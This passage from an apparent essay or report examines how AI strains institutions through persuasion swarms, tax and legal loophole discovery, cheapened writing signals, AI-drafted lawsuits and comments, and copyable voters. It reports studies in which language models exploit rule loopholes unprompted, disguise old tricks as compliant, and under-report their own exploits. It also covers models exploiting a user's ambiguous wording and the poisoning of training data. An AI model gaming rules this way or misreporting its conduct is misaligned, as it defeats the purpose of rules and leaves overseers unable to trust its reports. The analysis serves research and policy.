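Two experiments tested false information more directly. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts (2008) ran a website for downloading unknown songs and reversed the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs seemed to be the favourites. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the best songs eventually recovered. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) added one false upvote or downvote to randomly chosen comments on a news website. A false upvote raised a comment's final score by 25 per cent on average, while other users corrected the false downvotes.

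A few fake signals can therefore have a lasting effect, but people can partly resist them. Both cases had very low stakes, since nobody risks much by downloading a bad song. People probably look harder for the truth before breaking a norm that their family or employer cares about.

### What real campaigns have achieved

In the best-studied campaign, which predates modern language models, the Russian Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016 to influence American politics. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. AI could remove some limits on such campaigns, because human staff are expensive and can manage only so many accounts. It would do less to spread content beyond a small group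 of users, unless AI agents were good at joining communities that earlier campaigns never reached.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, appeared in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but this does not show that they changed the results. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of AI swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". The case that swarms could manufacture consensus rests on a plausible mechanism and small experiments. There is no documented example of a swarm changing a society's norms, but this is only weak reassurance because a successful swarm might go unnoticed.

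### Defences

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this protects people from being persuaded. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what people learned about it. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. When people also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

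The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of every group realised they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Learning the chatbot's purpose was more useful, but a dishonest campaign could lie about that, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that such a warning may lose its effect as people get used to it. The benefit of a warning may also depend on the setting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a sponsored product about 61 per cent of the time when a chatbot promoted it. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance, the figure was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

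Knowing whether each account belongs to a separate human being would help more against swarms. Schroeder and colleagues recommend better evidence of where posts come from, along with ways for people to prove that they are human without giving their names. They admit that many people have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that dissidents may depend on anonymity. If each convincing fake account cost $20, a million would cost $20 million, but the 40 in the example above would cost only $800. Identity checks would therefore protect a national debate better than a local one. An AI system with money could also pay real people to post for it.

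People may learn to ignore apparent majorities online. That would weaken both swarms and honest majorities, and a government could try to discredit a protest by claiming that the protesters were bots. Regular surveys of randomly chosen people would be a better guide to what others think, because extra accounts cannot change who is in the sample. The Riyadh experiment suggests that people act on such figures when they trust them, so the polling organisation would become an obvious target.

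AI could also help the targets of persuasion. Nobody can check 37 factual claims during a 14-minute conversation, but an AI adviser might. It could also work out a chatbot's goal and tell the person using it, even if the campaign kept that goal secret. Schroeder and colleagues propose similar "AI shields" that would mark posts likely to come from a swarm. They have not tested these shields, and they warn that swarms could file false reports to get honest users marked instead.

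Such an adviser would be well placed to persuade its user, and outsiders may try to influence what it believes. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers. They think the network is mainly aimed at the programs that collect training data for language models.

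## Whether AI can find gaps in written rules faster than they are closed

Someone can profit from a gap in a tax code without persuading anyone, because the law as written already allows it. In 2021, Schneier argued that AI could find thousands of such gaps. That was mostly a forecast, but researchers have since tested parts of it. Language models can now find many of the loopholes that people had already found, and at least one that seems to be new. They are much worse at judging whether a scheme works. Whether loopholes accumulate also depends on legislators and courts, who close some quickly and leave others open for decades.

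### Rules with the amendments taken out

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems and trained language models to score well in them. Of these, 32 copy real rules on matters such as insiders' share sales, drug patents and airline tickets. Amendments later closed loopholes in all 32, and the researchers removed these amendments from the simulations and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 put those loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

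The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs receive scores and training changes the model to score higher. Each round had five steps:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, and writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides which actions each plan involves, what would happen and how many points the plan would earn. The first model never sees the list of possible actions or the formulas for their effects.
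3. A plan that breaks any of the current rules earns no reward. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. Training shifts the model towards the plans with the higher rewards.
5. If a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, software writes a patch, a new rule that closes the loophole, and adds it to the rules for the next round.

In the airline system, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, but it proposed "hidden city" tickets: booking a flight that stops at the traveller's real destination and skipping the last leg. It advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on without the passenger, and keeping the frequent flyer number off the booking. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

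After ten rounds, the trained model had rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the amendments on average. The table compares this result with those of three methods that also generated 60 plans per system but did not change the model.

| Method | Amendments rediscovered | Strategies that matched an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Repeated sampling from the untrained model | 53.75% | 84.34% |
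| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches added | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Four smaller models rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the amendments after the same training. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total number of discoveries.

The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when asked to "hack this system", but it almost never refused when the task was to score points. When Liu and colleagues asked it to judge the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. A company that relied on its model to report such behaviour would miss most of it.

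In a longer test of five of the real systems, the model kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds, from 12 in the rules on basketball salaries to 65 in those on airline tickets. Its best scores mostly came early. Later plans often reworded an old trick to sound compliant, because the patch had banned a visible sign of the trick but not the mechanism behind it. In the last round, however, no plan passed the checks in four of the five systems, so the patches had evidently become hard to get round, at least for this model. They might also have become a burden on honest users, since the airline system had gained 54 rules that all travellers would have to follow.

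### How much of this is memory

The untrained model found almost 54 per cent of the amendments when it tried 60 times, so training added about seven and a half percentage points. The model may have remembered many of them. Liu and colleagues took the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models learn from. For example, travel websites have explained hidden city tickets for years, including the advice about luggage. About nine in ten strategies repeated something people already knew about, which also suggests this. After near-duplicates were removed, 13 per cent of the trained model's strategies matched no amendment. An AI judge, not a lawyer, rated whether such strategies were feasible.

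The invented worlds, such as a magical academy, are a better test because no website explains their loopholes. Repeated sampling found 60.6 per cent of the loopholes planted there, so the model can't have been relying only on memories of particular cases. It may have recognised the type of loophole, since the planted ones were built from ten familiar patterns, such as schools pushing out weak pupils to raise their graduation rate. Human advisers also work partly by recognising patterns, so this would still be a useful skill.

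Reinforcement learning did worse than repeated sampling in the invented worlds, finding 52.1 per cent of the gaps. However, a model trained only on the real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on both sets of planted gaps than models trained on those sets. This suggests that the training taught the model something general, although the figure is inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

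The scores depend on AI judgments. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 matches between a strategy and an amendment, and accepted about 90 per cent of the simulator's readings of the plans. But no airline, court or competitor reacted to any plan, so a plan with a high score may not make a profit in practice. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. The study is good evidence that a model can start exploiting rules without anyone asking it to, but weak evidence that it can find kinds of loopholes nobody has described.

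### A harder test in tax law

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, had a human expert grade the schemes that language models wrote. They collected 36 known strategies for reducing American taxes, mostly from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list. The public sources leave out the details of how the strategies work, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each one.

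The researchers then gave two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant law, the starting facts and the goal behind each strategy, and asked them to invent the steps. The expert gave the top grade to 11 of o1-preview's 36 plans and 7 of Claude's. In another test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known strategy, and the best got it exactly right slightly more than half the time. These low scores suggest that the models had not memorised the strategies, and show that none could reliably produce workable ones.

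One of o1-preview's top-graded plans appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxpayer owns 80 per cent of a trust fund that holds a straddle with $1 million at stake on each side. The fund sells the losing side first and passes $800,000 of the loss to him. Other investors then put in more money, which reduces his share to 10 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side and passes him only $100,000 of the gain. He can report a net loss of $700,000, even though the fund has lost nothing.

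The other investors report a net gain of $700,000, so the group saves tax only if those investors pay at lower rates or have losses of their own. Congress had restricted straddles, but the plan avoids the restrictions by selling both sides in the same year.

The top grade meant that the plan worked under the laws in the prompt and made basic commercial sense. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) later called the plan "probably a loser in court" in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*. They added that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS, but still described it as a wake-up call.

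Models were worse at recognising when a strategy would fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that it could no longer work, then asked the models whether the altered strategy was viable. In American tax law, a viable strategy has a reasonable enough basis that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, even if it would lose in court.

| Who judged | Sabotaged strategies called viable, out of 36 |
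|---|---|
| A tax expert | 0 |
| o3 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 |

Blair-Stanek and colleagues rewrote the sabotaged steps until the first three models, which reason before they answer, never called a sabotaged strategy legally correct. That result is therefore not evidence that the models are good at detecting sabotage. The models graded other models' complete plans poorly. The correlation between o3's grades and the expert's was 0.48.

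Anyone using such models to search for loopholes therefore still needs people to sort the results. One in four of the 72 complete plans earned the top grade. If an expert took five hours to check each plan and charged $1,000 an hour, finding one that worked would cost about $20,000. Most households couldn't afford that, but a company hoping to save millions easily could. A model that could check its own plans would cut the cost to almost nothing. Newer models can probably do some of this checking already, and a superintelligent AI would presumably do it well, so the need for human checkers offers little long-term protection.

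### Models that understand the purpose and ignore it

AI can understand what people meant by a rule and still exploit its wording. Raghavan and Schneier worried about a different case, in which AI exploits rules because it fails to grasp what people meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but also to comply with a user. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

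In another test, the models acted as tax agents and read a rule with conditions of the form "A and B or C", which can mean two things. Some models tended to choose whichever reading produced the lower tax bill. Others, including small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, did not exploit the ambiguity. All were told to favour one side, so the test doesn't show that they would exploit the ambiguity without that instruction, but it does show that teaching a model what a rule is for won't be enough if its goal rewards getting round the rule.

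### Searches and simulated opponents

Ordinary search programs can also look for loopholes once somebody has turned the law into code. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) did this for a small set of American, European and Bermudan rules. Their program tried many ways for an imaginary multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. The plans they compared all produced the same sales in the same countries, so large differences in after-tax profit had to come from the legal structure.

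The most profitable plans relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. They make up the Dutch part of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, the scheme that Google and Apple used. Officials could use the method to see which provisions to amend. However, the researchers chose the laws with this tax scheme in mind, and translating the full tax law of several countries into code would take far more work.

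A litigant can also exploit court rules by using valid procedures to exhaust an opponent. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated court cases in which each side could request documents, file motions or offer to settle. A program trained by reinforcement learning won 74 per cent of its cases, with settlements counting as half a win. GPT-4o won 43 per cent without training for the task, and a simple hand-written strategy won 25 per cent.

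The programs found sequences of legal moves that caused delay and drove up the other side's costs. But the trained program was rewarded partly for burdening its opponent, so this result is hardly surprising for that program. The hand-written strategy scored highest on Badhe's measure of exploitation, which makes it doubtful that the measure captures cleverness.

Defenders can learn too. In the MIT thesis *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) set a language model that planned tax avoidance against another that acted as an auditor. The planner found more effective versions of a known scheme, the auditor developed more targeted ways to detect them, and the advantage shifted back and forth between them. A real tax authority would struggle to keep up in this way because it may not see a scheme until years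 after taxpayers start using it.

### Signs of use outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that anyone has used AI to find gaps in written rules. In March 2026 the IRS named AI for the first time in its annual list of the worst tax scams, according to CFO Dive, because scammers can use it to impersonate the agency and gather information, but this is ordinary fraud with better tools. If banks or accountants have used AI to find legal gaps, as Schneier believes, they have good reason to keep it secret, since publicity would encourage lawmakers to close the gaps.

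Tax authorities are adopting AI as well. Horton (2026), in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, reports that Britain's tax authority, HMRC, is giving licences for Microsoft's AI assistant to 29,000 staff, and that its AI chief wants to use AI in designing future services and policy. HMRC has also asked for access to Claude Mythos, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Wants to Test Its Systems With Anthropic Mythos* (2026). But it wants to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its computer systems, not in the tax code.

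### Discovery against amendment

The speed of amendment matters because loopholes accumulate when they are found faster than they are closed. Suppose, for illustration, that AI helps taxpayers find 40 loopholes a year and the legislature closes 10. The number of known loopholes still open would then grow by 30 a year.

| Situation | Found each year | Closed each year | Change in open loopholes after five years |
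|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature works at its usual pace | 40 | 10 | +150 |
| Legislature works three times as fast | 40 | 30 | +50 |
| Legislature tests drafts first | 8 | 10 | −10 |

In the first situation, a country that started with no open loopholes would have 150 after five years. If it then tested every bill with AI before passing it, and only eight loopholes a year got through, the backlog would shrink by just two a year and take 75 years to disappear.

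The last row also leaves out gaps in the laws already in force. Suppose those laws contain 400 undiscovered loopholes, and AI finds a tenth of the remaining ones each year. It would find 40 in the first year and 36 in the second. If the legislature closed 10 a year, the backlog of discovered loopholes would peak at about 170 after 14 years and be cleared about 40 years after the start. A more capable AI would find the same loopholes sooner, so the backlog would peak earlier and at a higher level.

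Patches can also fail. If half of them just moved the gap elsewhere, as patches often did in the 100-round experiment, the legislature would be closing only five gaps a year.

Gaps in written rules have taken years to close in the past. According to Fratrič and colleagues, companies used the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich to avoid tax from roughly 2000 to 2020. A 1984 American law let makers of brand-name drugs delay a cheaper competitor for 30 months by suing over a patent, and some companies obtained several delays in a row until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Some companies also paid competitors to stay out of the market. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2013 that such deals could break competition law. Liu and colleagues found that their model proposed fixes for these two problems in the same order as Congress and the Court addressed them. It then proposed limits on tactics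 such as switching patients to a slightly altered drug just before a cheap copy arrives. Congress had not passed any of the bills against that tactic by 2026.

Counting loopholes also treats them all as equally harmful. One loophole that costs $10 billion a year does a hundred times as much damage as 100 loopholes that cost $1 million each. If officials knew which were the largest, closing ten a year might protect most of the revenue. Widely used loopholes leave traces in tax returns, which helps officials find them, so the greater danger may be a very profitable scheme that only a few companies use.

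### Courts that look at the purpose of a law

Judges can sometimes close a loophole without an amendment to the law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it a few days later. This followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

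That case, *Gregory v. Helvering*, gave rise to the economic substance doctrine. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* that the doctrine lets the government disregard a transaction that technically complies with the tax code but has no meaningful economic purpose apart from saving tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. When it applies, a transaction has to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully, and the taxpayer needs a substantial reason for it besides federal income tax. A straddle whose two sides cancel out would be unlikely to meet either condition, which may be one reason o1-preview's strategy would probably lose.

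The software in Liu's experiment wrote a separate patch for each loophole, whereas courts can apply one doctrine to thousands of schemes that no legislator has heard of. If courts would reject 32 of the 40 loopholes found each year, the legislature would need to amend the law for only eight, fewer than it closes each year.

However, a court can reject a scheme only after an official has spotted it and brought a case. Suppose a scheme saves $1 million in tax and the tax authority has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. The penalty is 40 per cent on top of the tax, the American rate for undisclosed transactions without economic substance. The taxpayer gains $1 million if the scheme goes unnoticed and loses $400,000 if it is caught, an average gain of $930,000. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 71 per cent before the scheme lost money on average. AI could help auditors catch more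 schemes, but it could also help taxpayers make schemes look ordinary, as Bhattacharya's planner did.

Reading laws by their purpose also makes it harder for honest people to know in advance what is legal. Courts are usually reluctant to convict someone when the wording of a criminal law doesn't clearly cover what they did. Purpose also helps less when a law depends on a particular fact. Price-fixing law, for example, normally requires an agreement, and pricing algorithms may be able to coordinate prices without one.

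A superintelligent AI could look for schemes that judges would uphold. It could use the many public records of past judgments to predict which business purposes a court will believe, and it might add just enough real investment to a scheme to make it pass. The government could use a similar system to predict which schemes it should challenge, but neither system could predict with certainty how judges would react once they realised that lawyers were designing cases around their likely rulings.

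Britain has tried to discourage whole classes of conduct. LexisNexis' *Finance Bill 2026* (2025) describes a general prohibition on promoting tax avoidance schemes that don't work, along with stronger penalties. Tax Journal reports that the resulting Finance Act expanded the anti-avoidance rules. These measures could stop a firm from selling one scheme to thousands of clients. They may be less effective against a taxpayer whose own AI system designs a scheme for her alone, unless the law treats the company behind the system as a promoter.

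### People who want the loophole to stay

Some loopholes, such as carried interest, stay open even after they are widely known, so a better search for loopholes would not have closed them. Another example is a type of trust that lets rich families pass on investment gains almost free of gift tax. In 2000 the US Tax Court upheld this arrangement and struck down part of a Treasury regulation that would have prevented it. Presidents Obama and Biden both proposed limits on these trusts, but Congress did not enact them.

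AI could create more such cases. North observed that organisations form around whatever the rules reward, so companies, advisers and employees may soon depend on a newly found loophole and lobby to keep it. This is a stronger argument for testing drafts than the arithmetic above, because a gap that officials find before a bill passes has fewer defenders, unless a lobbyist put it there on purpose.

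*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI in this way so that Congress or the Treasury could shut down a strategy before taxpayers adopted it. Whoever runs the search has to keep the results secret until the loopholes are closed, because taxpayers could use the list to exploit them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies but gave all 36 to researchers at the IRS.

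## What happens when institutions' assumptions about people stop holding

A law with no loopholes can still stop working if its drafters assumed something about people that is no longer true. Employers, journals and courts have long assumed that good writing takes effort. Election laws assume that each body holds one person and that a new voter takes years to grow up. Copyright, patent and competition law assume that a human made the work or devised the plan. AI has already made it possible to produce good writing with little effort, with measurable effects. The rules for counting people have held mostly because no AI system can vote yet, so nobody has tested them. Courts have continued to require a human author, and some legislators have begun to redefine what counts as an agreement to fix prices.

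### Letters that anyone can write

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can convey information because it is harder for some people than for others. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Suppose an interview is worth 3 units of time and effort to any applicant, and writing a good application letter takes a strong applicant 1 unit but a weak one 5. The strong applicant gains 2 units by writing, while the weak one would lose 2 and so doesn't write. An employer who interviews only people who sent good letters will meet only strong applicants, even if the job involves no writing.

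If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, everyone writes a letter and the employer learns nothing from them. With 10 strong applicants, 40 weak ones and 10 interviews, an employer choosing at random would meet two strong applicants on average, down from ten. Each applicant now has a one-in-five chance of an interview. That chance is worth 0.6, so a letter that costs 0.1 is still worth writing. A strong applicant can't restore the old situation by refusing to use AI, because her letter would cost 1 and look like all the others.

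The letter was useful because writing it took weak applicants more effort than strong ones, and it fails as a signal when AI removes that difference. If AI had cut the effort to 0.1 for strong applicants but only to 3.1 for weak ones, weak applicants would still have stayed away and the letter would have worked as well as before.

Something close to this has happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each application letter for a coding job fitted the advertisement. Before language models came into wide use, a letter that fitted one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their letters also tended to do the job better. After language models came into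 wide use, employers gave much less weight to fit, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without letters. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage once employers had little except price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, but the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only about 1 per cent, so the main effect was on who got the work.

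Real employers could use other information. In April 2023 the site gave members who paid more a button that writes an application for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about 5 million letters sent before and after the button was introduced. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It fell further among employers who had hired recently, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner. The correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and replies rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs.

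The simulation and the real market differ partly because the simulated employers could not look for new evidence. Switching to reputation still has drawbacks. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the facts employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, and newcomers have no reputation to show. The letter has largely failed as a signal on this site, but hiring has held up over the few months anyone has measured.

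A superintelligent AI would presumably also make it easy to produce other evidence, such as portfolios, take-home tests and video interviews. Employers would have to rely on evidence it could not produce for an applicant, such as an exam in a supervised room or the word of people who have worked with her for years. That evidence takes longer and costs more to gather, and it favours people who already have experience or contacts.

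### Good prose in science

Polished English in a scientific paper used to suggest to an editor that the author had taken care and had grown up or studied somewhere with good English teaching. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI has made it a weaker sign of both.

Researchers studied 2.1 million papers that scientists posted online between 2018 and June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to guess which ones AI had helped to write. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. An editor who still took complex prose as a good sign would now often favour weaker work.

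Scientists who started using AI also posted more papers than similar scientists who did not. The increase was 43 to 89 per cent for people with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24 to 46 per cent for people with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, depending on the archive. Some of that increase is a real gain in access, because scientists should not need to write like native English speakers to have their work considered. Kusumegi and colleagues can't prove that AI caused the increase, since productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. They also warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by the writing may judge them by the author's university, which would again exclude many of the same people.

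Reviewers have to read all these papers. Submissions to ICML, a large machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to AAAI, another big conference, doubled in one year to more than 30,000, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The field was also growing fast, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that similar counts from ICLR, a third conference, do not show that automation caused the growth.

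Peer review also depends on people doing laborious work, because an editor assumes that whoever wrote a report has read the paper. For its 2026 conference, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two rules. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper or polishing a report but not for judging the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that acceptance rates under the two rules were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent, and that scores hardly differed. Reviews under the looser rule were slightly longer.

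In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5 per cent of those under the looser rule. The true figure under the ban may be higher, since a detection program classed only about half of those reviews as written by humans, though such programs make mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that moderate AI help did not change which papers were accepted. It doesn't show what would happen if reviewers stopped reading the papers, because even the looser rule forbade that.

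There are signs that some of these assumptions, such as the assumption that people write peer reviews, have already stopped holding. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI wrote about 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 in full. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this estimate but notes that it has not been peer-reviewed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 papers at the conference that had both human and AI-written reviews, and found that the human reviewers' scores better predicted the final decisions. But the people making those decisions had read the reviews, so the comparison mostly shows which reviewers they trusted.

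### When effort kept people out

Unlike the effort of writing a job application, the effort of drafting a lawsuit was always a poor test of whether a person had a case, because getting it done depended on having money for a lawyer or the education to do without one. When AI does the drafting, courts lose little information and many people gain access to them.

For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the share had reached 16.8 per cent by the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from about 23,000 a year to 41,490, while cases with lawyers did not decline. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits. It was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting is much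 of the work, and close to zero in areas such as patents. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share containing AI-written text rose from almost none before 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026.

Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to showing this by comparing other litigants with prisoners, who file in the same courts but mostly cannot use a chatbot. Self-representation among the other litigants rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. All three work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but the court figures come from public records.

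Zhang and colleagues also give a simple model of a person's choice that helps explain why more lawsuits might not mean more victories. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 20 per cent of the time and spends $3,000 worth of effort on the papers. AI then cuts that effort to $500.

| Size of the claim | Best choice before AI | Best choice with AI |
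|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Drop it | Drop it |
| $10,000 | Drop it | Sue without a lawyer |
| $20,000 | Hire a lawyer | Sue without a lawyer |
| $30,000 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

The person with a $10,000 claim can now go to court, which she couldn't do before. The person with a $20,000 claim is also better off. He gets $3,500 on average (20 per cent of $20,000, less $500), compared with $2,000 if he had hired a lawyer. But his chance of winning has dropped from 60 to 20 per cent. In this example, AI makes both people better off but fills the courts with cases that mostly fail.

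Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared recent complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others that did not. Identifiable first-time filers made up a larger share of the AI group than of the other, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are behind the surge in filings. Complaints in the AI group cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest, and they won no more often. A judge who used to take a page of citations as a hint that a complaint was serious can no longer do so.

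The table also leaves out the court's own workload. Shah and Levy counted the motions, orders and other entries that each court's self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By mid-2025 the total was 158 per cent above its level before AI, both because there were more cases and because each one generated more entries. Cases were taking no longer to finish. But only Congress can add federal judges, so if the numbers keep rising, either cases will take longer or judges will give each one less attention. People still have the right to sue without a lawyer, and more of them now use it. The difficulty of using it had kept the workload manageable, and no other limit has yet replaced it.

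Texas homeowners can appeal if they think the authorities have overvalued their house and therefore overtaxed it. In an experiment reported in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households in Dallas County and gave them all a website with instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half also got an AI chatbot, and 78 per cent of those households used it. Among households given the chatbot, 50.5 per cent appealed without hiring an agent, compared with 41.4 per cent of the others.

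Everyone had the same forms and evidence, so the chatbot seems to have helped people decide how to use them, for example which neighbouring houses made the best comparison. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* reports a smaller gain among ethnic minorities and homeowners with less education or cheaper houses, but these estimates are imprecise. The main result is about filing and doesn't show how much tax anyone saved.

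Unequal use matters here because property owners share the tax burden. Suppose half the owners in a town of identical houses win a 10 per cent cut in their valuations, and the town raises its tax rate to collect the same total. The owners who appealed pay about 5 per cent less than before, and their neighbours pay about 5 per cent more. If everybody appealed and won the same cut, all the bills would return to their original amounts. A tool that makes appeals easier could therefore leave the people who don't use it worse off than if nobody had it.

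### What officials learn from public comments

American agencies must invite public comments before they make most regulations, and officials used to be able to take a comment as a sign that somebody cared, because writing one took effort. Canary Media reported that in June 2025 the air quality board for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered campaign platform. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed their votes, but nobody has shown that the comments decided any member's vote.

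This does not seem typical so far. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found very few AI-written comments in two federal proceedings, though one of them had only 61 comments. (Claude wrote the post from the researchers' prompts.) Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected a much larger set of 42.3 million comments on federal rules from 2016 to 2026. After grouping near-identical comments, they found that about 30 per cent of commenters brought specialised knowledge. When agencies changed or added provisions that people had commented on, they adopted a commenter's wording 11 to 26 per cent of the time and paraphrased it another 12 to 32 per cent. The process has kept working, at least for comments that contain information officials didn't have.

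A nurse who could never have written a formal comment on a proposed rule might now send one written by a chatbot, but it might contain little of what she knows. When Spangher and colleagues had language models respond to proposed rules, only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' points matched anything that human commenters had said. The models criticised in general terms and left out evidence and personal experience. Most also leaned towards the government's view, agreeing with up to 68 per cent of the claims from government commenters but as little as 26 per cent of those from labour unions.

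Officials can cut corners in the same way. The law requires agencies to consider what people send them, and a written reply has served as evidence that somebody did. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that an agency can now produce the reply without much thought. If AI wrote both the comments and the replies, every step in the procedure would still take place, but the procedure would no longer ensure that officials consider the public's views.

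### A voter that can copy itself

"One person, one vote" is a fair way to count people partly because no one can quickly create voters who will side with them. A child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may not vote as her parents do. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that AI systems with a claim to moral status might copy themselves far faster than people have children. If each copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win elections.

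If an AI that could vote doubled its number of copies every day, there would be more than a million after 20 days. After 28 days there would be about 268 million, more than the roughly 155 million people who voted in the 2024 American presidential election. The copies would start out with the same opinions, so making them would amount to buying votes. If each copy cost $10 to run on election day, a million votes would cost $10 million.

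Several repairs are possible, and each gives up something.

| Rule | Effect of copying | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system votes | None | Unjust if some AI systems have interests that matter as much as ours |
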